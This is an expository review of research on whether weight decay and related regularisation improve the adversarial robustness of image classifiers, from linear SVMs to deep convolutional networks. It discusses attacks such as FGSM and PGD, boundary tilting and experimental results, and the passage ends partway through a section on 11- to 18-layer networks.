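# Why weight decay and regularisation stop improving adversarial robustness in deep, non-linear networks

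## Adversarial examples, weight decay and the question

A neural network can classify ordinary test images well and still fail on copies that look unchanged to a person. These copies are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Weight decay is a much older technique that shrinks all the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) by a small fraction at each training step, usually to stop the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. It is a common form of regularisation, the general name for methods that constrain a model in this way.

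In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin (2018) argued that strong weight decay makes a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, harder to fool with adversarial examples. They also found some benefit in a small network trained on handwritten digits. But they wrote in their closing remarks that the story gets more complicated with deeper models and harder datasets, and that in their experience, the more non-linear the model becomes, "the less weight decay seems to be able to help". They gave no measurements for this and didn't name any network.

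They offered two guesses about the cause. The limitation might be superficial, in which case closer attention to the scale of the logits (the raw class scores) during training could help. Or the high non-linearity of deep networks might be a fundamental obstacle. They call weight decay a "first-order" method, meaning that it works through the slope of the network at each data point. That slope is a poor guide to a function that bends sharply nearby.

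If the logit scale is the cause, a better choice of penalty or temperature might restore the benefit. If the non-linearity is the cause, tuning weight decay will not be enough. The evidence that the effect fades was two researchers' experience, so researchers need to check whether it fades at all before trying to explain why.

### Measuring robustness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found a very close adversarial example for every sample in every network they studied. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel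 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still about 50%.

Two measures of the size of a change to an image recur in this literature. The L2 norm is the change's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm an attacker's change may have. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivated the L∞ norm by the precision of digital images. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel loses any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not depend on one.

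The usual budgets are larger than that. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists those of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. These are quite different tests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An L2 attacker can change a single pixel value by the full 0.5, which the L∞ budget does not allow.

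Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. The input margin of an example is the distance to the nearest point that the classifier assigns to a different class, in other words the size of the smallest perturbation that works. The two are related. If δ*(x) is that smallest perturbation, and a misclassified input counts as having margin zero, then

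robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε.

Robust accuracy at one ε is a single point on a curve of accuracy against ε, and the curves for two networks can cross. Suppose every input margin of network A is 0.4, while half of network B's are 0.1 and half are 1.0. At ε = 0.3, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 50%. At ε = 0.5, A has 0% and B still has 50%. B has the larger average margin (0.55 against 0.4), even though its robust accuracy is lower at ε = 0.3.

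The robustness ranking of real models can change with the perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the budget from the benchmark's reference value and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trained one small network with and without weight decay and found that which version was more robust depended on the budget. Single-budget results are still common. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 conference papers reported only one threshold. A claim that weight decay "helps" or "does not help" therefore means little unless it specifies a norm and a budget.

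### The attacks

Researchers can't compute exact input margins for large networks, so they estimate them with attacks. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

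x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

For a two-class linear model this is the most damaging change the L∞ budget allows.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

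*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) distinguishes the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, from PGD, which accepts any that works within the budget. The Carlini-Wagner objective is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, which is positive exactly when the classifier errs.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences, which does not depend on the overall scale of the logits. The remaining two are FAB, a minimal-perturbation attack, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce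 and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

A network with K classes produces K logits z₁, …, z_K, and the largest decides the predicted class. With two classes a single raw score s(x) is enough, and its sign decides. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

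pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Here τ is the temperature, normally 1; higher values make the probabilities more even. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class.

If a network outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, it gives that class a probability of 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Multiplying all three logits by five reduces the loss to about 0.00005, while raising the temperature to 4 instead increases it to 0.73. The prediction is the same in both cases. Applying the same factor at every input doesn't change the decision boundary or any input margin, so the logit scale affects the network's confidence but has no direct effect on its robustness.

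It can have an indirect effect, because training depends on the loss. As p_y approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes, so an example that the network already classifies with great confidence stops influencing the weights. Tanay and Griffin saw weight decay as a kind of temperature control: smaller weights give smaller logits, so correctly classified examples keep contributing to the loss. Galloway and colleagues note that in a network without biases or normalisation, whose units apply the ReLU function max(0, z), multiplying the weights of all l layers by a factor a multiplies the logits by exactly aˡ. Cutting all the weights by 10% therefore reduces the logits of a 4-layer network of this type by about a third and those of a 32-layer one by about 97%. This makes logit scale a natural first explanation to consider for why weight decay stops helping in deep networks. The vanishing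 gradient can also disable attacks that rely on it. This is one cause of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because attacks fail to find the adversarial examples that exist.

### What weight decay does to the weights

Gradient descent moves the weights w against the gradient of the loss, by an amount that the learning rate η sets. Weight decay of strength λ adds a second movement:

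w ← w − ηλw.

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step keeps 99.995% of every weight. After 10,000 steps with no opposing gradient, about 61% would remain. In practice, the gradient of the loss counteracts this decay, and the weights settle where the two roughly balance.

Under plain gradient descent, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss has the same effect as weight decay, since the gradient of the penalty is λw. This is why many people use "L2 regularisation" and "weight decay" as synonyms. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence does not hold for Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately.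 *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates the result and lists gradient descent with momentum as another exception.

Two papers that both report a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ may therefore have regularised their networks differently. The notation also varies. Loshchilov and Hutter write the decay as w ← (1 − λ)w, so their λ corresponds to ηλ above. The reasons for using weight decay have changed too. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is now often credited with stabilising training, and finds that it slows the growth of the loss's sharpness, which is curvature with respect to the weights. Adversarial robustness is a separate matter, because it depends on how the output responds to the input.

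### Slopes, Lipschitz constants and adversarial training

The input gradient ∇ₓs is the derivative of the score with respect to the input, and its norm is the local slope. The Lipschitz constant extends this from a point to a region. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, over all inputs (global) or near one input (local). Szegedy and colleagues bounded it for a whole network by multiplying the constants of its layers. They stressed that a small bound rules out nearby adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

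However, the slope matters only relative to the score. Halving a network's outputs halves its Lipschitz constant but, as Galloway and colleagues point out, changes neither its predictions nor its vulnerability. If |s(x)| = m and s has a Lipschitz constant K around x, no change to x shorter than m/K in L2 norm can flip the sign of s. Weight decay can lower K, but if it lowers m by the same factor, the guaranteed distance m/K stays the same.

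Adversarial training targets robustness directly by training the network on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a two-level problem, in which the inner level finds the allowed perturbation of each example that maximises the loss, and the outer level finds the weights that minimise the average of those losses. In practice, PGD computes the perturbations against the current network throughout training. Their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Adversarial training specifies a norm and a perturbation budget, whereas weight decay specifies neither, and its shrinking step doesn't depend on the data.

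### Depth and non-linearity

Tanay and Griffin's remark does not distinguish between deeper models, harder datasets and greater non-linearity. Depth, the number of layers, is easy to confuse with non-linearity, which here means how much the slope ∇ₓs changes between x and x + δ for perturbations δ within the budget. In a ReLU network the slope is constant inside small regions of input space and jumps at their borders, so one has to measure the change over a distance of about ε rather than at a point.

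The second conjecture depends on this quantity. Tanay and Griffin estimate the distance from an input to the decision boundary as s(x)/‖∇ₓs(x)‖, which is exact if the slope never changes. If the score is 2 and the slope is 1, the estimate is 2. But if the slope rises to 9 after a distance of 0.2, the score reaches zero at 0.4. PGD can exploit that rise because it computes a new gradient at every step. Mądry and colleagues call PGD a "first-order" adversary because it uses only gradients. Unlike the "first-order" training in Tanay and Griffin's remark, it is not tied to a single linear approximation at x.

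A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix, so its slope is the same everywhere. For such networks, *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves that gradient descent with weight decay gives a solution more robust to noisy test data than gradient descent without it. The theorem covers signal reconstruction with random noise, not attacks on classifiers, but it shows that weight decay can still improve robustness to noise in a network with many layers.

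Non-linearity can also vary while depth stays fixed. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports an experiment on a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. The density of linear regions near the data dropped late in training. This drop was correlated with the strength of weight decay and seemed to come earlier when the decay was stronger. If this holds more widely, weight decay affects non-linearity as well as being limited by it.

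Researchers often use depth as a proxy for non-linearity. Galloway and colleagues expected their 4-layer network to be "more linear" than a 32-layer one because it had an eighth of the depth. They also had some direct evidence, because PGD gained little over FGSM on the small network, as one would expect if the slope hardly changes within the perturbation budget. But the two networks also differed in width and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Non-linearity can also help robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, and pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can be flat around each training point and still give different points different outputs.

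## How weight decay makes a linear classifier more robust

A linear classifier for two classes gives an input x the score s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant called the bias. Rescaling w and b together doesn't move the decision boundary, so weight decay can improve robustness only by changing which boundary training finds. Tanay and Griffin worked out how it does this.

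### The size of the weights rescales the loss

Let d(x) be the signed distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Dividing the score by the length of w gives this distance, so

s(x) = ‖w‖ · d(x).

If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, y·d(x) is positive for a correctly classified point and negative for a misclassified one. Training minimises the average of

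f(‖w‖ · y d(x))

over the training set, where f is the loss function. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, f(z) = max(1 − z, 0). Logistic regression uses the softplus loss, f(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is the cross-entropy for two classes. For a given boundary, ‖w‖ merely stretches or compresses the loss along the distance axis. But this changes how much each training point counts, and therefore which boundary has the lowest loss.

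Suppose two points both lie 0.5 from the boundary, one on the correct side and one on the wrong side. With the softplus loss and ‖w‖ = 10, their losses are 0.007 and 5.007. A point's influence on the boundary depends on the slope of the loss, which is 148 times steeper for the misclassified point. With ‖w‖ = 0.1, the losses are 0.67 and 0.72, and the slopes differ by only 5%, so the correctly classified point has almost as much influence as the misclassified one.

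Tanay and Griffin derived the two extremes. When ‖w‖ is very large, both losses are approximately

‖w‖ · max(−y d(x), 0),

which is zero for every correctly classified point. Training then minimises the average distance by which points fall on the wrong side, a quantity close to the training error. When ‖w‖ is very small, both losses are approximately a straight line,

α − β ‖w‖ · y d(x),

with α = β = 1 for the hinge loss, and α = ln 2 and β = ½ for softplus. Every point now counts equally, however far it is from the boundary. The average loss is α − β‖w‖·d_adv, where d_adv is the mean of y·d(x) over the training set. Minimising the loss therefore means maximising d_adv, which Tanay and Griffin call the adversarial distance. Adding the penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss moves a classifier between these extremes, because a larger λ makes ‖w‖ smaller.

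### Mean distance and tilt

The mean distance has a simple geometric form. Let i and j be the centroids (average images) of the two classes, and suppose that the classes have the same number of training images. Changing the bias adds to the distances in one class exactly what it takes from those in the other, so b cancels out of the mean. What remains is

d_adv = ½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and the line that joins the centroids. With the centroids 2 apart, d_adv is 1 at a tilt of 0°, 0.5 at 60° and only 0.09 at 85°. The maximum, at 0°, belongs to the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average.

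Because b cancels out, maximising d_adv determines the direction of the boundary but not its position. Tanay and Griffin note that very strong regularisation can leave an SVM's boundary badly placed, with very high training and test error. Their example is an SVM that classifies 1s against 8s at λ = 10⁷. A larger mean distance also doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy at a given ε, as the comparison of networks A and B showed.

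Training can produce a tilted boundary because tilting doesn't always reduce accuracy. Tanay and Griffin (2016) showed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that accuracy can stay almost the same when the boundary tilts towards a direction in which the images barely vary. For example, if the data have a variance of 1 in the original direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the points. If the angles are measured from the line between the centroids, the same tilt divides the mean distance to the boundary by about six.

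Tilting the boundary can also lower the training loss. Suppose one mislabelled or unusual image lies among the images of the other class. A classifier may be able to fit it by using a tiny difference in a direction of low variance, which lowers a loss that counts mainly misclassified points. With enough weight decay, the many correctly classified points outweigh the odd one, and the boundary stays close to upright. Tanay and Griffin proposed this as a working hypothesis and tested it on SVMs.

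An older explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that linear classifiers are vulnerable because images have many pixels, so tiny changes to each one add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score grows with the number of pixels in the same way. They trained an SVM to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and repeated the experiment with the images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 size of the perturbation needed to make 99% of test digits fail rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, and the perturbation looked no smaller to a person. More pixels therefore don't make a linear classifier easier to fool, at least when they come from enlarging the image.

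### Support vector machines on handwritten digits

Tanay and Griffin (2018) trained SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 values of λ between 0.1 and 10⁷. With strong regularisation, the boundary was parallel to that of the nearest centroid classifier, and the mean distance from the images to the boundary was at its largest. As λ fell, the boundary tilted towards directions of low variance and fitted the training data better. With the weakest regularisation, it fitted the last few misclassified images, but the mean distance became very small. The severity of this effect depended on how hard the two digits were to separate, as shown by a comparison of 7s and 9s with 0s and 1s.

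The mean distance was highest at large λ and the training error was lowest at small λ, so maximising distance conflicts with minimising training error. Test error was lowest at an intermediate λ. Increasing λ up to that value improves both test accuracy and mean distance, while increasing it further raises the distance but lowers test accuracy.

In their 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin tried seven levels of regularisation on classifying 3s against 7s. The tilt ranged from about 4° at the strongest level to about 83° at the weakest. By the formula above, the mean distance at the weakest level is about an eighth of that at the strongest. As the hypothesis predicts, at the three weakest levels the training error approached zero while the test error rose, and the weights lay increasingly along directions of low variance.

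Tanay and Griffin also found that regularisation can fail to protect a linear classifier when the images are preprocessed. They tried two standard methods: rescaling each pixel by its own variation, and whitening, which rescales combinations of pixels so that all have the same variance. They again chose the regularisation that gave the best performance. Test error was low, at 1.2% and 1.5% respectively, but the tilt measured back in pixel space was about 86° and 90°. After whitening, a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to produce an adversarial example. Both methods magnify directions in which the images hardly vary, so a small weight on a rescaled feature can correspond to an enormous weight on the original pixels. An L2 penalty protects against small pixel changes only if it acts on weights that multiply pixels, and in a deep network only the first layer has such weights.

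### Translation and scaling

Adversarial training changes the same loss in another way. An L2 attacker with budget ε moves every training point a distance ε towards the boundary, or across it, so the loss becomes

f(‖w‖ · (y d(x) − ε)).

Galloway and colleagues describe adversarial training as a translation of the data relative to the loss, whereas weight decay rescales the loss. For example, with ‖w‖ = 10 and the softplus loss, two correctly classified points at distances of 0.3 and 2 from the boundary have losses of 0.05 and practically zero. Adversarial training with ε = 0.2 raises the first loss to 0.31 and leaves the second practically zero. Reducing ‖w‖ to 1 instead gives losses of 0.55 and 0.13. Weight decay therefore also raises the loss on distant points, while adversarial training mainly affects points near the boundary.

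For an L∞ attacker the calculation uses ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The FGSM perturbation lowers y·s(x) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so FGSM training of logistic regression minimises the average of

f(y s(x) − ε‖w‖₁).

Weight decay with the same norm, known as L1 weight decay, minimises the average of

f(y s(x)) + λ‖w‖₁.

Adversarial training puts its penalty inside the loss function, while L1 weight decay adds its penalty outside. Once the classifier is confident enough, the softplus curve flattens and the inner penalty fades, but the outer penalty never does. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this favoured adversarial training, and in this sense they considered L1 weight decay the more pessimistic of the two.

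Galloway and colleagues objected that the inner penalty fades only for predictions that are confident and correct, which requires ε to be small compared with the distances in the data. When they trained on 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, the loss stayed on the steep, straight part of its curve for much of the training, where the inner penalty acts just like the outer one. The weights shrank until few remained above zero. At ε = 0.5, training failed altogether because the perturbation was large enough to make the classes overlap. Strong weight decay fails more mildly, since it makes the classifier underfit but doesn't move the data.

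### Regularised SVMs as robust optimisation

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the outer penalty also corresponds to an attacker, but an unusual one. This attacker has a single budget c to share among all m training points, so that the lengths of the perturbations δ₁, …, δ_m add up to at most c. If no linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, then minimising the hinge loss under the worst such attack is equivalent to minimising

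Σ max(1 − y s(x), 0) + c‖w‖.

Moving a point a distance δ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖δ, so perturbations with a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. Since no boundary separates the data, at least one point is always misclassified. That point is on the sloping part of the hinge, so moving it the full distance c in the worst direction raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖. For any w and b, the worst-case loss therefore equals the ordinary loss plus the penalty c‖w‖.

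The theorem holds for other norms if the penalty uses the dual of the norm that measures the perturbations. L2 is its own dual, while the dual of L∞ is L1, which is why ‖w‖₁ appears in the FGSM formula. Weight decay penalises the squared norm, but Xu and colleagues point out that the squared and plain versions are equivalent once the penalty's strength is adjusted.

This is a weaker guarantee than the usual definition of robustness requires. Robust accuracy assumes an attacker who can move every test image by ε, and for that attacker the penalty belongs inside the loss. A shared budget of c, divided evenly among 6,000 training images, moves each by only c/6,000. Xu and colleagues considered the per-image assumption too conservative for many purposes, since it allows the worst case to happen to every image at once. Their theorem also concerns the training loss, and it doesn't give a value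 of λ that protects test images up to a chosen ε. It does support the idea that regularisation stops a few awkward training points from determining the boundary, which is why Tanay and Griffin cited it.

### Threes and sevens under attack

The best-known test of weight decay on a linear classifier uses FGSM on MNIST 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that their logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of clean test images and 99% of attacked ones. Galloway and colleagues used L2 weight decay to reduce the error under attack to 59%, while the error on clean images rose to 4%.

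Much of this improvement came from the initial weights, which were set to the average 3 minus the average 7 instead of random values. This "expert initialization" points in the same direction as the nearest centroid classifier and has a tilt of zero. Before any training, it already accounted for 39 of the 40 percentage points, with a clean error of about 5.2%. The 10,000 training steps with λ = 0.05 mostly recovered some clean accuracy. The 59% result is therefore good evidence that an upright boundary is more robust, but provides little evidence about whether weight decay can produce one.

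Their training runs that started from random weights are a better test of that. With λ = 3.25 and 50,000 steps, L2 weight decay gave an attack error of 64% at about the same clean error.

| Classifier | Clean error | FGSM error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original logistic regression | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7, no training | about 5.2% | about 60% |
| Same start, then L2 weight decay, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
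| Random start, L2 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Weight decay alone therefore adds about 35 points, though at 65 times the strength used in the headline result. The baseline figures come from the earlier paper, so differences in training procedure may explain part of the gap.

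L1 weight decay did better than L2 at the same λ, as expected, because FGSM is an L∞ attack and L1 is the dual norm of L∞. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) studied the choice of regularisation norm for linear classifiers that also undergo adversarial training. They found that when data are scarce, the choice matters more as the perturbations grow.

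FGSM training gave the lowest attack error at a similar clean error, so it was a better defence against this attack than weight decay. Galloway and colleagues still preferred L2 weight decay because it held up reasonably well against both this attack and a second one. The second attack set a small number of pixels to full brightness, at the positions where the FGSM-trained classifier had its largest positive and negative weights. About 20 pixels reduced that classifier to chance. Because this attack was designed around the weaknesses of the FGSM-trained model, the comparison somewhat favours weight decay.

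The error is still 59%, but ε = 0.25 is a very large budget for an upright boundary. The perturbation adds a visible 3 to an image of a 7, or a visible 7 to an image of a 3, and Galloway and colleagues judged some of the resulting images ambiguous even to a person. A tilted boundary fails under much smaller changes that look like noise.

### When the classes are separable

The account so far seems to conflict with a classical result. If a linear boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, reducing λ towards zero leads to the hard-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest training point. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) calls this the maximally robust classifier, because no other linear boundary keeps every training point correct under a larger perturbation. The paper also shows that gradient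 descent approaches it in the L2 norm without weight decay if training continues long enough. By this measure, weight decay cannot improve robustness on separable data, and strong weight decay can only reduce it.

The conflict disappears once we distinguish the points' minimum distance to the boundary from their mean distance. Suppose each class has 100 training points in a plane. In one class, 99 points lie at (1, 0) and one outlier at (−1, 0.2). In the other, 99 lie at (−1, 0) and one outlier at (1, −0.2). The hard-margin separator passes between each outlier and the nearby 99 points of the other class, tilted about 84° from the vertical. It classifies all 200 points correctly, but every point is only about 0.1 from the boundary. The vertical boundary through the origin misclassifies the two outliers but is 1 away from each of the other 198 points.

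At ε = 0.05, the hard-margin separator has a robust accuracy of 100% on these points, and the upright boundary has 99%. At ε = 0.2, the hard-margin separator drops to 0%, while the upright boundary stays at 99%. Strong weight decay favours the upright boundary, which is less robust on the worst training points but about ten times farther from the points on average.

Tanay and Griffin produced the same effect with images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. On these data an SVM found the upright boundary. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5%. With regularisation, the SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a tilt of about 3°. Without it, the SVM fitted all the training images, including the pure noise, and tilted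 by about 87°. Its adversarial perturbations became barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks, even though the classifier was linear.

Weight decay can make a linear model more robust even when the training data contain no mistakes. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They studied linear models with more input dimensions than training examples, where a true weight vector θ* determined the labels without error. Some λ above zero gave better robustness on new data than the limit λ → 0.

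Their explanation is clearest for regression, where the model predicts a number and the measure is squared error. They split the learned weights into a part along θ* and a part at right angles to it. Let P be the squared error in the first part and O the squared size of the second, which should be zero. They considered perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged, so the attacker can exploit only the second part. For inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected error under attack is

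P + (1 + ε²)·O + √((8ε²/π)·O·(P + O)).

Without an attack, this is P + O, so both errors count equally. Suppose a weakly regularised model has P = 0.50 and O = 0.20, while a more strongly regularised one has P = 0.62 and O = 0.10. The first has slightly lower error on ordinary inputs (0.70 against 0.72) but higher error at ε = 0.4 (0.97 against 0.91). Increasing λ shrinks O by a larger proportion than it raises P, and an attack makes O count for more.

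A model that fits every training example exactly has to use directions that are irrelevant to the true answer, and an attacker can exploit those directions. This can happen even when the model has a large margin on the training set. For classification, Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression on perturbed inputs and again found that the robust version of the hard-margin separator did worse on new data than a regularised classifier. They added weight decay to adversarial training, so the result is weaker evidence for weight decay alone.

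Stopping training early had a similar effect to increasing λ in these experiments. Gradient descent approaches the hard-margin separator only in the limit, so a classifier trained briefly without weight decay is already somewhat regularised. The measured benefit of weight decay in a linear model therefore depends partly on how long the unregularised model was trained.

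## What experiments found, from small networks to deep ones

Inside each of its linear regions, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier, so there is some reason to expect weight decay to help it too. Tanay and Griffin worked this out for a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. Near an image x, some of the hidden units output zero. Replacing their rows in W₁ with zeros gives a matrix W₁ˣ, and the score is then

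s(x) = W₂W₁ˣ x + a constant that depends on the region.

The length ‖W₂W₁ˣ‖ scales the loss as ‖w‖ does in a linear classifier, except that it varies from image to image. It can't exceed ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖, so weight decay limits it for every image by shrinking both layers. Correctly classified images should then count for more in training, but only experiments can show whether this moves a curved boundary away from them.

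### The first reports

The early reports were negative. Goodfellow and colleagues put an L1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, and trained it on MNIST. Tanay and Griffin quote their finding that a coefficient of 0.0025 "was too large" and left the network stuck with over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but "conferred no regularization benefit".

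This evidence is thin. Galloway and colleagues object that it is one data point from one trial, on a network of unreported depth. They also could not tell whether Goodfellow and colleagues used the penalty alone or with adversarial training. The penalty was L1 on a single layer rather than L2 weight decay on all of them, and the quoted result includes no error rate under attack.

According to Galloway and colleagues, early work, including that of Szegedy and colleagues, tested weight decay briefly or merely acknowledged it as a possible defence. Researchers then generally dismissed it because they didn't see adversarial examples as a problem of overfitting, and later papers mostly repeated this preliminary conclusion. Some researchers also required that a defence not seriously harm accuracy on clean images, which discouraged them from trying strong weight decay. By 2020, Guo, Chen and colleagues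 could state as background, in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, that weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) do not work properly against adversarial examples.

### LeNet on handwritten digits

Tanay and Griffin tried again with LeNet, a small convolutional network whose early layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. They trained one copy on MNIST with λ = 10⁻⁴ and another with λ = 10⁻¹. Everything else was the same: 50 epochs (passes through the training images), batches of 300 images, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, which carries 90% of each step over into the next.

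The weaker setting was close to no weight decay. On its own, it would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.5% over the roughly 10,000 training steps, even allowing for momentum. The stronger setting would have shrunk them by more than 99%.

Strong weight decay reduced test error on clean images to 1.2%, about equal to the training error, compared with 1.6% for the other copy. The filters were also smoother. Some were recognisable edge detectors, and others were a uniform grey.

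To compare robustness, Tanay and Griffin took one random image of each digit and tried to turn it into the next digit, with 9 becoming 0. They followed the gradient in small steps until the network gave the new label a probability of 0.95. A network with smaller logits needs a larger change to reach that probability, even if its boundary is in the same place, so they set each network's temperature to make its median confidence on the test set 0.95. The perturbations for the strongly regularised copy still had larger L2 norms and looked more meaningful to a person.

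Tanay and Griffin's result is the clearest positive one for weight decay alone in a non-linear network, and weight decay did not reduce clean accuracy. But the result rests on ten images and two training runs. Tanay and Griffin judged the perturbations by eye and did not measure robust accuracy at any perturbation budget. They cautiously described the result as a benefit "at least in simple setups".

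### Four layers on colour photographs

Galloway and colleagues moved to CIFAR-10 with a network of three convolutional layers and one final layer, with about 185,000 weights. It had no biases and no batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. They trained one version with an L2 penalty of λ = 10⁻³ and one without, then attacked both with 20-step PGD in the L∞ norm.

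The version with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate at budgets below 16/255, and the largest difference was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the version without weight decay did better, although accuracy had fallen to around 15%. Weight decay also helped when Galloway and colleagues swapped pixels at random, whatever proportion they swapped.

However, both versions seem to have had adversarial training. The paper describes training for 50 epochs on clean images and then 200 epochs on PGD examples, and defines the two networks as the results of this procedure with and without weight decay. It also attributes the highly textured filters of the version without weight decay to PGD training. If so, the 3 to 6 points measure what weight decay added to adversarial training, not how much it achieves alone.

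The same paper compares the small network with a 32-layer WideResNet that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. A WideResNet has unusually wide layers and shortcuts that carry a block's input around the block. The WideResNet was more accurate under L∞ attacks with budgets up to about 40/255, and the small network was more accurate at larger budgets.

These results do not isolate the effect of weight decay at two depths, because they do not compare the WideResNet with and without it. The public model was already trained with weight decay, which *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists as 2 × 10⁻⁴. The small network also had only 0.4% as many weights as the WideResNet, and its training used label smoothing, which replaces all-or-nothing target labels with softer ones.

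Galloway and colleagues also cite an earlier paper by some of the same researchers on shallow convolutional networks with strong weight decay. Under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, these networks came closer to the adversarially trained WideResNet than several other published defences did, with about 1% as many weights. This again suggests that weight decay helps in small networks, but the comparison doesn't measure how the effect changes with depth.

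### Networks of 11 to 18 layers

In a much larger experiment, *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using only clean images. VGG-11 is a plain stack of 11 layers, and ResNet-18 adds shortcuts. SENet-18 is similar to ResNet-18 but also learns how much weight to give each channel (the output of one filter). RegNetX-200MF is a small network from a later family, also with shortcuts.

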